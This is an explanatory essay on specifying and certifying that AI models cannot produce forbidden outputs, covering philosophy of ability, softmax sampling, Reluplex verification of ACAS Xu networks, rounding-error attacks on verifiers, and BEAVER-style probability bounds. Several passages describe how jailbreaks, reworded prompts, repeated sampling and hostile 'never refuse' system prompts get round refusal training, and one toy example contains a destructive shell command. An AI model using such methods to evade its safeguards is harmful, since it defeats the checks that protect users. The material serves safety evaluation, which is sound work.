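# Specifying and certifying that an AI model cannot produce certain outputs or take certain actions

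## What a claim that a model cannot do something has to specify

An inability claim is a claim that an AI model, or a larger system built around one, cannot produce outputs or take actions of a specified kind. Developers make such claims about their products, outside evaluators try to check them, and lawmakers have begun to demand them. The claims rest on different kinds of evidence, and "cannot" means something different for nearly every kind. The evidence may be a mathematical proof for a small network, but for a commercial chatbot it is more often a filter on the answers, a safety test that found no such outputs or actions, or a record of what the developer kept out of the training data.

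Suppose a user asks a chatbot for working instructions for making a nerve agent, and the chatbot declines. When a journalist asks about it, the developer replies that the chatbot "cannot" answer such requests. Four different situations would fit that reply.

A developer who says that a model cannot give certain chemistry instructions may mean any of four things. The model may lack the knowledge that a correct answer requires, so that no wording of the request will produce one. It may have the knowledge but be trained to decline such requests, in which case a differently worded request may still get the answer. A separate filter may read what the model writes and withhold it, so that the model produces the instructions but the user never sees them. Or the developer may mean only that its testers tried many prompts and none of them worked. That result is compatible with missing knowledge, trained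 refusal or a filter, and also with a working prompt that the testers overlooked.

These situations differ in what would end the inability. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on language models and assertion, distinguishes inabilities that end when an impediment is removed from those that end only when something missing is added. A person who knows English but cannot use it because of a brain lesion has an impediment. Refusal training and filters are impediments in this sense, while a lack of chemistry knowledge is an absence. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction for models, between "latent" capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which require further training.

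The user who reads the refusal sees none of this. One failed request is weak evidence in any case, because a model may fail through chance variation in its output, ambiguous wording or a fault in how the tester's software reads the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failure as an observation, not a diagnosis. Repeated failures add only limited evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that success on a capability test depends heavily on the examples chosen and on how skilfully the user asks, which makes it particularly hard to be sure that a capability is absent.

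### How a language model produces text

A more basic obstacle to a literal "cannot" is how these models write. Strictly speaking, as Shanahan explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. It does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot.

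Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the parts of such a system. A tokenizer splits the user's text into tokens. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. An inference procedure turns the scores into probabilities, usually with softmax, and picks one token using a sampling rule. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the result, repeating this until the model produces an end-of-text token or the answer reaches a length limit.

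For logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and a temperature $T > 0$, softmax gives token $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The exponential of a finite number is greater than zero, however negative the number. Every numerator is therefore positive, the denominator is finite, and every token in the vocabulary gets a probability above zero. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its tokens,

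$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

and a finite product of positive numbers is positive. Under plain sampling, where the software draws each token from the full distribution, no string within the length limit is strictly impossible. That includes correct instructions for a nerve agent, even from a model whose training data contained no chemistry at all. (Computer arithmetic makes a small exception. Single-precision numbers below about $10^{-45}$ round to zero, so at temperature 1 a token whose logit trails the highest one by more than roughly 104 gets a true zero.)

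Suppose that only three tokens could start the chatbot's reply, and that the model gives "I" (as in "I can't help with that") a logit of 12, "Sorry" a logit of 10 and "Sure" a logit of 2.

| Opening token | Logit | Plain sampling, T = 1 | Plain sampling, T = 2 | Two highest tokens only, T = 1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 12 | 0.88076 | 0.7275 | 0.8808 | 1 |
| Sorry | 10 | 0.11920 | 0.2676 | 0.1192 | 0 |
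| Sure | 2 | 0.00004 | 0.0049 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the chance that a reply opens with "Sure" is about one in 25,000. Doubling the temperature halves the gaps between the logits, which raises the chance to about one in 200. Suppose that, at temperature 1, half of the replies that open with "Sure" go on to give correct instructions and no other replies do. Each request then has a 2 in 100,000 chance of producing correct instructions. With the same model and settings, somebody who sends the request 100 times has a 0.2 percent chance of getting them at least once, and somebody who sends it 50,000 times has a 63 percent chance.

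Other sampling rules give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. Top-k sampling draws only from the k highest, and nucleus sampling from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, say 0.95. With k at 2 and the total at 0.95, none of these rules can open the reply with "Sure", so every string that begins that way is impossible. But this depends on the prompt and the settings. If a reworded request raises the logit of "Sure" from 2 to 13, greedy decoding opens with "Sure" every time. With the original prompt, "I" and "Sorry" together reach only 0.99996, so a nucleus total of 0.99999 would make "Sure" possible again. Software can force a zero more directly by masking, which removes chosen tokens from the distribution at each step.

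Knowing that a model has a positive probability of producing an output also reveals little about what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and draws every token at random from the vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer that any language model has ever given. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 300-token answer is $10^{-1500}$, and nobody would conclude from this that UNIFORM can explain chemistry. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason, uses two probability thresholds. Below a tiny bound ε, a correct answer counts as a "statistical impossibility"; above a much larger bound δ, the model solves the task reliably; between them, the outcome is uncertain. The chatbot in the toy example, at 2 in 100,000, would fall short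 of any sensible δ. Whether it falls below ε depends on the value chosen for ε, so that value is the most important number for an inability claim to specify.

### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim has to state the tolerated probability, the system, the forbidden set (the outputs or actions that must not occur), the oracle (the procedure that decides whether an output belongs to that set), the people who have access and the resources they bring, the period covered, and the confidence that the evidence supports.

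The claim has to specify how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the system. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability as what an AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, so the evaluation setting is part of the definition. This setting is everything a tester holds fixed: the model version, the software around it, the inputs, the sampling method, the tools and the effort spent.

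The oracle is easy to overlook, but it can change the claim completely. Harding and Sharadin discuss a test by Zou and colleagues (2023) of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round refusal training. The test counted a jailbreak as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the harmful request. By that standard, confident nonsense about nerve agents belongs to the forbidden set, but it would not if the oracle were chemists checking whether the recipe would work. The same model could therefore fail the claim under the first oracle and satisfy it under the second.

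Filled in with invented values, the developer's one-word claim might look like this.

| Part | The nerve-agent example |
|---|---|
| System | The October 2026 version of the chatbot as the developer's own app serves it, with its system prompt, temperature 1, the output filter on and no web search |
| Forbidden set | Replies with instructions from which a trained chemist could make a nerve agent |
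| Oracle | Two chemists read every reply, and a reply belongs to the set if either of them thinks the instructions would work |
| Access and resources | Anyone with an ordinary account and up to 1,000 requests; no access to the parameters or the sampling settings |
| Tolerated probability | Below 1 in 100,000 per request |
| Period | Six months, or until the developer changes the model or the filter |
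| Confidence | 95 percent, from 300,000 test requests without a failure |

The last figure comes from the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent requests, which is $(1-p)^n$ if the true failure rate is $p$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$, which for 300,000 requests is 1 in 100,000. At that failure rate, a user who makes all 1,000 requests has nearly a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer should also say whether the tolerated probability applies to a request or to a person.

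The calculation holds only for requests like the ones in the test. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, explain why this matters more for language models than for people. Classical test theory, the framework behind most school examinations and, they argue, behind most AI benchmarks, treats a score as true ability plus random error. For a language model they propose instead

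$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the observed score on item $i$ and $\theta_i$ the underlying ability. The term $s$ is a shift due to the wording, $r$ a shift due to settings such as temperature, $g$ a shift due to context such as the system prompt, and $\epsilon_i$ the random remainder. Repeating one wording ten thousand times averages out $\epsilon_i$ and leaves $s$ exactly where it was. A test suite with a single phrasing per question can thus look large and still say little about an attacker who tries other phrasings.

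Each meaning of the developer's "cannot" requires different entries in the table. If the model lacks the chemistry knowledge, the developer can define the system as the parameters alone and allow attackers almost any access except further training or outside documents. If the claim relies on the filter, the developer has to include the filter in the system and exclude attackers who have a copy of the model. If the developer means only that testers found nothing, the claim can cover only the prompts and effort that the testers used.

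### What "can" means in philosophy

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) argued that to say something can happen is to say that it is compossible (jointly possible) with certain facts, and that context settles which facts those are. One of his examples was Tim, a time traveler who lies in wait in 1921 to shoot his grandfather. Tim can do it, given his fine rifle, long practice and easy target, but he can't, given that Grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis held that both statements are true. His other example was speaking Finnish. An ape can't, because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could, given his own larynx and nervous system, but not given that he had never had the training. He thought it reasonable to choose either the narrower or the wider set of facts, but not to waver between them.

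Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects to Lewis's account that compatibility with the facts is too weak a condition for ability. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it, and with who happens to be President, which has no bearing on whether anyone can speak Finnish. Garrett also recounts James Van Cleve's complaint about a man menaced by a crocodile: if the man can escape relative to some facts but not relative to others, there seems to be no unqualified answer to whether he can escape. In notes published after his death, Lewis moved to another view, on which a person is able to do something when no obstacle to it would persist if things were slightly different. These objections count against defining ability as compatibility, but two people who disagree about a "cannot" may still be holding different facts fixed.

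The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) draws a related distinction between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has only the general ability to serve, but gains the specific ability when standing at the service line with racquet and ball in hand. The entry also reports Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Alfred Mele separates simple from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but had no control over the result. UNIFORM's ability to write about chemistry is also simple in this sense.

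The best-known theory of ability, with roots in Hume, is the conditional analysis, which holds that a person has the ability to do A if and only if they would do A if they tried. It fits many cases but fails in both directions. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. This person would take one from the bowl if they chose to, but the aversion prevents them from choosing to, so the conditional is true even though they lack the ability. In the other direction, a good golfer who tries to sink an easy putt and misses surely had the ability to sink it, even though the conditional is false of that putt.

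Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues (2017) propose that a person is able to do A when there is some practically available action such that, if they tried to do it, they would do A. For the person with the aversion, reaching for the sweet is not available. The encyclopedia entry points out that they do not say what makes an action available, which is close to the original question. Others compare abilities to dispositions. A crystal glass full of styrofoam packing is still fragile although it would survive a blow; philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. Similarly, a person may keep an ability while something prevents its exercise. Randolph Clarke replies that if the person has no control over the obstacle, there is an ordinary sense in which they cannot do the thing while it is there. Romy Jaster's more recent view replaces the single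 conditional with a proportion, so that an agent has an ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high share of the relevant situations in which they intend to. This easily accounts for the missed putt, and the proportion closely resembles a success rate on a test.

### Harding and Sharadin's analysis of model abilities

Harding and Sharadin apply the conditional analysis to machine learning. Roughly, they say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They leave open whether models are agents, and most of their work is on defining "tried" in a way that does not depend on the answer.

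They identify the model with its parameters and architecture, which together define the function that computes the logits. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling rule, the system prompt, any filters and the wording of the request as background conditions. They admit that this boundary is largely a matter of convention. Their rule of thumb is that a feature evaluators hold fixed in every evaluation may count as part of the model, and that very elaborate surrounding software may amount to a new model.

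An output counts as an attempt at a task when the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test: the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change does not matter. For example, a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give another number when 24 replaces 23, but should still answer 57 when "plus" replaces "+". If the model is told to output 57 whatever the question, it still gives the right sum, but replacing 23 with 24 makes no difference, so the output is not an attempt at addition. Harding and Sharadin concede that the test has limits. In translation, for instance, any change to the input matters to the task, and some cases may require examining the model's internal workings.

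By this definition, a model can do a task if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, its attempts succeed reliably across many queries. To check this, evaluators run many queries under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that are not attempts, and measure how often the rest are correct.

A model needs only one favourable set of conditions to count as able to do something, so it counts as unable only if there are none. A single prompt that works reliably therefore refutes a claim of inability, but a thousand failed prompts do not prove one, because an untried prompt might work. Suppose that the 300,000 test replies in the nerve-agent example were all plain refusals. They would be reasonable evidence that ordinary users of the app will not get the instructions. But an evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin would discard every refusal as a non-attempt, leaving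 no evidence about whether the model is able to write them.

Harding and Sharadin's requirement of reliable success also needs care in safety work. A model that gives a correct chemical recipe in one of fifty attempts does not succeed reliably, but its success rate is far too high for a developer who tolerates only 1 in 100,000. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge in a note that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern, and that the threshold has to vary accordingly.

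*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses Harding and Sharadin's account to define what such evaluations are about. Some newer definitions differ. *The Master Key Hypothesis*, for example, counts a capability as present when average performance over a distribution of queries and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small rewordings. A model that gives the nerve-agent instructions only in reply to one peculiar prompt lacks the capability under this definition, but has it under Harding and Sharadin's if the prompt works reliably. Average performance is a reasonable measure for choosing a product but the wrong one for assessing the risk from an attacker, who will keep using the peculiar prompt after finding it.

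### A model that refuses and a model that needs a document

A chatbot may know the chemistry needed to answer a harmful request and still refuse. Developers commonly produce this behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model further on people's preferences between answers. Harding and Sharadin think that this usually changes how often a model attempts a harmful task, but not how well it does when it tries. They note that this training adjusts the parameters far fewer times than the training before it, that its algorithms penalise large departures from the original model, and that jailbreaks and modest retraining undo it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly distinguishes capabilities, where more always helps performance, from propensities, where both too much and too little can hurt it. A report can therefore say that the refusing chatbot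 does not give the instructions, but if even one jailbreak reliably yields correct instructions, it is false to say that the model cannot give them.

When a model has a perfect filter, the combined system lacks the ability, but the model itself keeps a general ability that the filter masks, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. Clarke's reply applies here too, because a user who cannot remove the filter is, in an ordinary sense, unable to get the instructions. Whether that is enough depends on who might obtain the model without its filter.

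Perfect refusal training, a case Harding and Sharadin raise themselves, is harder for the theory. If training left a model that would never attempt the task under any prompt, most people would say it had removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, just as Lehrer's sweet-hater would take the sweet if they chose to. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing Mandelkern's repair and measuring how available an action is by the total probability of the strings that would carry it out. This is sensible, but under plain sampling softmax keeps that total above zero. Availability therefore comes in degrees, and somebody still has to decide how low the total must be for an action to count as unavailable.

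A model that lacks the chemistry knowledge may still write correct instructions when the user pastes a technical document into the prompt. The prompt is a background condition, so the model seems to succeed under some set of conditions and therefore to have the ability. Harding and Sharadin anticipate part of this problem. If the document contains the recipe and the model merely repeats it, the best explanation of the output is copying. An evaluator can confirm this by changing a step in the document and finding the same change in the answer. Such a model can copy, but its success is no evidence that it can design a synthesis.

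The document may instead hold only general background, from which the model works out the steps. The output then responds to the details of the question, so it counts as an attempt, and the model can do the task in those conditions. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to measure the difference by recording a model's success on a task with nothing added, with correct prerequisites supplied, and with corrupted ones. A model that scores 2 percent unaided and 80 percent with the right background (invented figures) lacks the information but has the skill to use it. As in Lewis's example about speaking Finnish, the claim "it cannot answer" is true only relative to certain conditions, in this case a prompt without the background.

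The choice between the two has practical consequences for the developer in the opening example. A claim about a chatbot without web search may hold fixed the absence of the document. Once the chatbot can search the web, it may fetch the document on its own, and the same claim about the same parameters becomes false. Even the copying case may matter for safety, because what a person can do with a model differs from what the model can do by itself. Harding and Sharadin leave that question for separate treatment, but observe that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it alone.

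## Mathematical proofs about a network's outputs: ACAS Xu and BEAVER

Even if many prompts fail to produce a forbidden output, an untried one might succeed. A mathematical proof can rule this out for every case in a stated range. By 2017, computer scientists could prove useful facts about small neural networks. They have only recently managed something comparable for language models, and only by asking a different question.

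### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes sensor readings about a nearby aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. An early prototype therefore replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. The networks also give an answer for every point between the table's finite entries. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover all of those points.

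Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance to the intruder ($\rho$), the angle to the intruder ($\theta$), the intruder's relative heading ($\psi$) and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 units in total. If the layers are equal in size, the network has about 13,000 parameters.

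Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. According to one of them, a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. "Directly ahead and flying towards" means any input in the region

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

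with distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. For every such input, the score for "clear of conflict" must satisfy

$$y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\, y_{\text{weak right}},\, y_{\text{strong left}},\, y_{\text{strong right}}).$$

This inability claim is almost completely precise. The forbidden set contains a single advisory, the oracle only compares five numbers, and the tolerated probability is zero.

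Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues wrote, tries to refute the claim by searching the region for an input at which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it finds one, the claim is false, and if it shows that none exists, the claim is proved. Most of the conditions are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, handles those quickly. The units are harder to handle because each one adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which has a bend at zero.

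A solver can remove the bend by splitting the problem into an active case, where $z$ is at least zero and the unit outputs $z$, and an inactive case, where $z$ is at most zero and the unit outputs 0. The unit is linear in each case. For example, a network might have one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two units $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$, and the output $y = h_1 + h_2$. To prove that $y$ never exceeds 1, the solver splits on $h_1$. If $h_1$ is active, $x$ is at least zero, so $h_2$ must be 0 and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $h_1$ is inactive, $x$ is at most zero, so $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The claim holds because neither case contains a counterexample. The solver doesn't need to split on $h_2$, because the split on $h_1$ also determines which case $h_2$ is in.

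Splitting on all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network would create $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids most of them. It temporarily allows a mismatch between a unit's input and output, tries to repair it, and splits on the unit only after five repairs. After a split, it also calculates tighter limits for the other units, as in the small example. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast for every network.

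The solver proved the head-on property for all 42 networks on which it was tested, in just under eight hours of computing. For a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", one network should have output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The solver found an input for which it output neither, confirming a fault already seen in simulations. The solver ran out of time on another property, that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, at any distance up to 60,760 feet and any angle.

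The head-on region, by contrast, spans 300 feet of distance and about seven degrees of bearing. The result does not cover an intruder 1,801 feet away. It also covers only the advice. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following it avoids a collision, and left that to later work.

### The floating-point objection

The mathematics behind Reluplex uses real numbers, but Katz and colleagues ran the solver in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds them. Exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of steps. They measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and rebuilt the equations whenever it exceeded $10^{-6}$. They acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness, so a result reported as proved could be false. Even the head-on result is therefore a careful computation and not strictly a proof.

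Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can make a verifier's guarantee false. They tested small image classifiers with MIPVerify, a verifier that certifies that no slight change to a given picture will alter the network's classification. They dimmed each picture until the verifier only just certified it, so that the worst permitted change left the correct class ahead by a margin comparable to the rounding error. Random adjustments of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel were then often enough to produce a misclassification that the verifier had ruled out.

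They tested 64 pictures on five software implementations of the same network calculations and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 combinations. Of these, 32 came from a fast algorithm with unusually large rounding errors. Each implementation had counterexamples of its own, so a proof about the parameters may hold on one graphics card and fail on another. A complete claim therefore has to specify the software and hardware that run the network.

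Jia and Rinard did not test ACAS Xu, and their attack depends on inputs chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier accepts. A property that holds with a comfortable margin would survive rounding, but proving that the margin is wide enough is harder. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger region and hoping that the difference absorbs the rounding error, since some networks magnify the error. They suggest verifiers that round every bound in the cautious direction, which ties the proof to one implementation, or networks whose arithmetic is so coarse that rounding cannot change the result.

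Work in this tradition continues on networks far smaller than a chatbot. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and still cites ACAS Xu as a sign that it may suit real-world networks. The smallest language model in the experiments below has about 3 billion parameters, more than 200,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues write in *BEAVER* (2025) that researchers generally consider sound verification infeasible for models of that size. Existing verifiers also assume that a network gives one fixed output for each input, whereas a language model samples its reply token by token.

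### How BEAVER bounds the chance of a compliant reply

BEAVER can handle large models because it addresses a narrower question than Reluplex does. Reluplex checks whether any input in a region leads to a forbidden output, whereas BEAVER is concerned with how likely the model's reply to a single prompt is to comply with a rule. BEAVER runs the model and uses its output probabilities without analyzing its parameters, so a larger model makes each step slower but doesn't change the method.

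Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that the model gives the complete reply $s$ to the prompt, which is the product of its token probabilities at temperature 1. The oracle $\Phi$ reads a complete reply and decides whether it complies. The quantity to find is

$$P = \sum_{s \,:\, \Phi(s) = \text{complies}} \mu(s).$$

This sum is infeasible to compute directly because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. BEAVER instead builds part of a tree called a token trie. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds one token, and each node stores the probability of the text that leads to it. The ends of the branches explored so far form the frontier. Each is a complete reply that the oracle has approved, a complete reply that it has rejected, or an unresolved text.

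At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved text. If the text is a complete reply, the oracle checks it. If it is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once (a forward pass) to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens and adds the continuations to the tree. Forward passes use the most compute. The process stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when BEAVER reaches its limit on forward passes.

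Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that must write a shell command listing all files in a folder. The oracle rejects any reply that contains `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` (which changes permissions) or the name of the system's password file. The tolerance is 0.08.

| Step | Text selected, with its probability | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | empty reply (1.00), `ls` (0.60), `ls -la` (0.36) | expanded | 0 | 1 |
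| 4 | `ls -la` as a complete reply (0.30) | complies | 0.30 | 1 |
| 5 | `ls` as a complete reply (0.18) | complies | 0.48 | 1 |
| 6–9 | `echo` (0.15), `rm` (0.12), `echo ~` (0.10), `rm -rf` (0.10) | expanded | 0.48 | 1 |
| 10 | `echo ~` as a complete reply (0.10) | complies | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11 | `rm -rf /home` (0.09) | expanded | 0.58 | 1 |
| 12 | `rm -rf /home` as a complete reply (0.09) | violates | 0.58 | 0.91 |

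After eight forward passes, every remaining text has a probability below 0.08, so the process stops. The lower bound is the total probability of the approved replies. The upper bound adds everything unresolved, on the assumption that all of it might turn out to comply:

$$P_{\text{LB}} = \text{approved}, \qquad P_{\text{UB}} = \text{approved} + \text{unresolved} = 1 - \text{rejected}.$$

Suppose that for another prompt, BEAVER has confirmed 0.90 of the probability as compliant and 0.08 as violating, with 0.02 unresolved. The chance of a compliant reply is then at least 0.90 and at most 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92. These bounds are sound, meaning they hold with certainty and have no sampling error. When BEAVER expands a text, it replaces the text with continuations whose probabilities add up to the text's own, so the total stays at 1. When it judges a reply, it only moves that reply's probability out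 of the unresolved part. The interval can therefore shrink but always contains the true value, so a user can stop the process at any point and still have valid bounds.

The order of expansion affects only the number of forward passes. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so any method that resolves every text with probability above the tolerance must expand every beginning above it. Always expanding the most probable text next expands exactly those beginnings. Wadhwa and colleagues use this to prove that no method that expands one text per forward pass can reach the tolerance in fewer passes. In their experiments, two other selection rules needed up to 2.4 times as many.

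Real vocabularies contain around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER has to discard most branches. It keeps at most 500 continuations per step, drawn from the top 99 percent of the probability, and counts the discarded probability as unresolved. This keeps the bounds sound but widens them.

### Tests on five open-weight models

Wadhwa and colleagues first posted BEAVER in December 2025 and reported new experiments in a revision from the second half of 2026. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. BEAVER requires the model's token probabilities, which a closed model's developer has but outsiders usually do not. A proof about the model itself is also most useful for open-weight models, because users who have the parameters can run the model without any filter.

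There were three tasks with 300 prompts each. In the privacy task, the prompt gives five people's email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails, and asks for a sixth person's. A reply violates the rule if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program that breaks off just before a line known to be insecure, and pattern-matching rules check the result. In the toxicity task, the model completes a sentence and the Detoxify classifier scores the text. Every prompt also came with a hostile system prompt, such as one that tells the model it is a data-recovery tool and must never refuse.

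Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the chance of a compliant reply is at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. BEAVER certifies a prompt as safe once its lower bound on that chance reaches 0.9, and as risky once its upper bound falls below 0.9. Until one of these happens, the prompt is undecided. The totals across all five models are as follows.

| Task | Certified risky | Certified safe | Open |
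|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 768 | 641 | 91 |
| Insecure code | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 |

BEAVER's baseline is a program that samples complete replies and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also sound, but repeated samples waste computation. On toxicity, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as the baseline did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, where a few short replies carry most of the probability, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the baseline needed 13 times as many passes.

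The safe verdicts matter more for an inability claim. BEAVER certified 43 percent of the privacy prompts as safe, but only 14 percent of the code prompts and 15 percent of the toxicity prompts. Nearly all the safe verdicts on toxicity came from the two Qwen3 models, while the other three models together had two in 900. BEAVER's advantage over sampling is also smaller for safe verdicts. It certified 641 privacy prompts as safe, compared with 635 for sampling, and 214 code prompts, compared with 126.

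Some of these prompts really are dangerous, but safety is also harder to certify than risk. BEAVER can certify a prompt as risky once it finds violating replies whose probabilities add up to just over 10 percent, and a few common replies may be enough. To certify a prompt as safe, it must find compliant replies that add up to 90 percent. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each of them improbable, and BEAVER leaves unresolved any that fall below the tolerance. In a separate test on the toxicity task, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, produced 301 chains of reasoning that ended in a decision to refuse. BEAVER could certify the answer that followed as safe for only one of them.

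With Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of safe verdicts from 24 to 93 out of 300, but it also raised the average number of forward passes per prompt from about 220 to more than 6,000.

"Safe" is a weak standard here. The worked example above, with its lower bound of 0.90, would count as safe even though the model breaks the rule in at least 8 replies out of 100. The developer in the nerve-agent example tolerated 1 failure in 100,000, which would require a lower bound of 0.99999. BEAVER could rarely reach that with the settings used in these tests, because the discarded branches alone held an average of 1.8 percent of the probability on toxicity prompts and 2.4 percent on code prompts, more than a thousand times the failure rate the developer tolerated.

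### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A released model receives many prompts, so Wadhwa and colleagues also certify whole collections of them. For each task, they paired each basic request with each of a set of automatically generated hostile system prompts, which gave between 4,096 and 10,000 combinations. They drew the 300 test prompts at random from these combinations. They then used the number of risky verdicts to compute a standard confidence interval for the proportion of the whole collection that would receive that verdict.

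With 95 percent confidence, for each of the five models, at least 42 percent of the privacy prompts are risky. For code prompts, the share is at least 27 percent for every model and at least 46 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. The models differ most on toxicity prompts, from at least 14 percent for Qwen3-4B to at least 90 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

These certificates can establish risk but not safety, because they count open prompts as not risky. The true share of risky prompts may therefore be far higher than the upper end of the interval. Certifying safety would require counting the safe verdicts instead. Qwen3-4B had 142 of these on toxicity, which by the same calculation would show that at least about 41 percent of the collection is safe. That figure would also be of little use against an attacker, who does not draw prompts at random and needs only one from the remainder.

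### Lower bounds on harm from Nazeri and colleagues

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, posted in July 2026, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues look for rarer failures by exploring the same kind of tree but steering towards the harmful branches. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt and record the model's internal activations on each. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a direction that tends to go with harmful text. The search then expands the branches that have a high probability and activations pointing in that direction. Whenever the oracle finds that a partial reply is already harmful, the search adds that reply's probability to a running total.

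That total is a sound lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply, because it counts only replies the search has found. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still valid. For a prompt asking Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, at temperature 1 with sampling from the ten most probable tokens, the lower bound was $4.25 \times 10^{-7}$. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful reply, so its lower bound was zero. In one case the search found an opening token so improbable that sampling would almost never produce it, after which the model gave harmful replies.

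However, the upper limits that Nazeri and colleagues report for sampling with Microsoft's Phi-4 correspond to only about a dozen replies, so it is unsurprising that none was harmful. A positive lower bound is also weak evidence against a model, since softmax gives almost every possible reply a probability above zero. The bound matters only if it exceeds the tolerated probability. The highest lower bound in their experiments, for a question about robbing a bank, was $1.34 \times 10^{-6}$. That would refute a developer's promise of less than one failure in a million, but not a promise of less than one in 100,000.

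The method can never show that a model is safe, because a lower bound of one in a million is consistent with a true chance of one in two. Nazeri and colleagues also report upper bounds, but these come from sampling and hold only with a stated confidence. BEAVER's two-sided bounds can support or refute a claim of safety.

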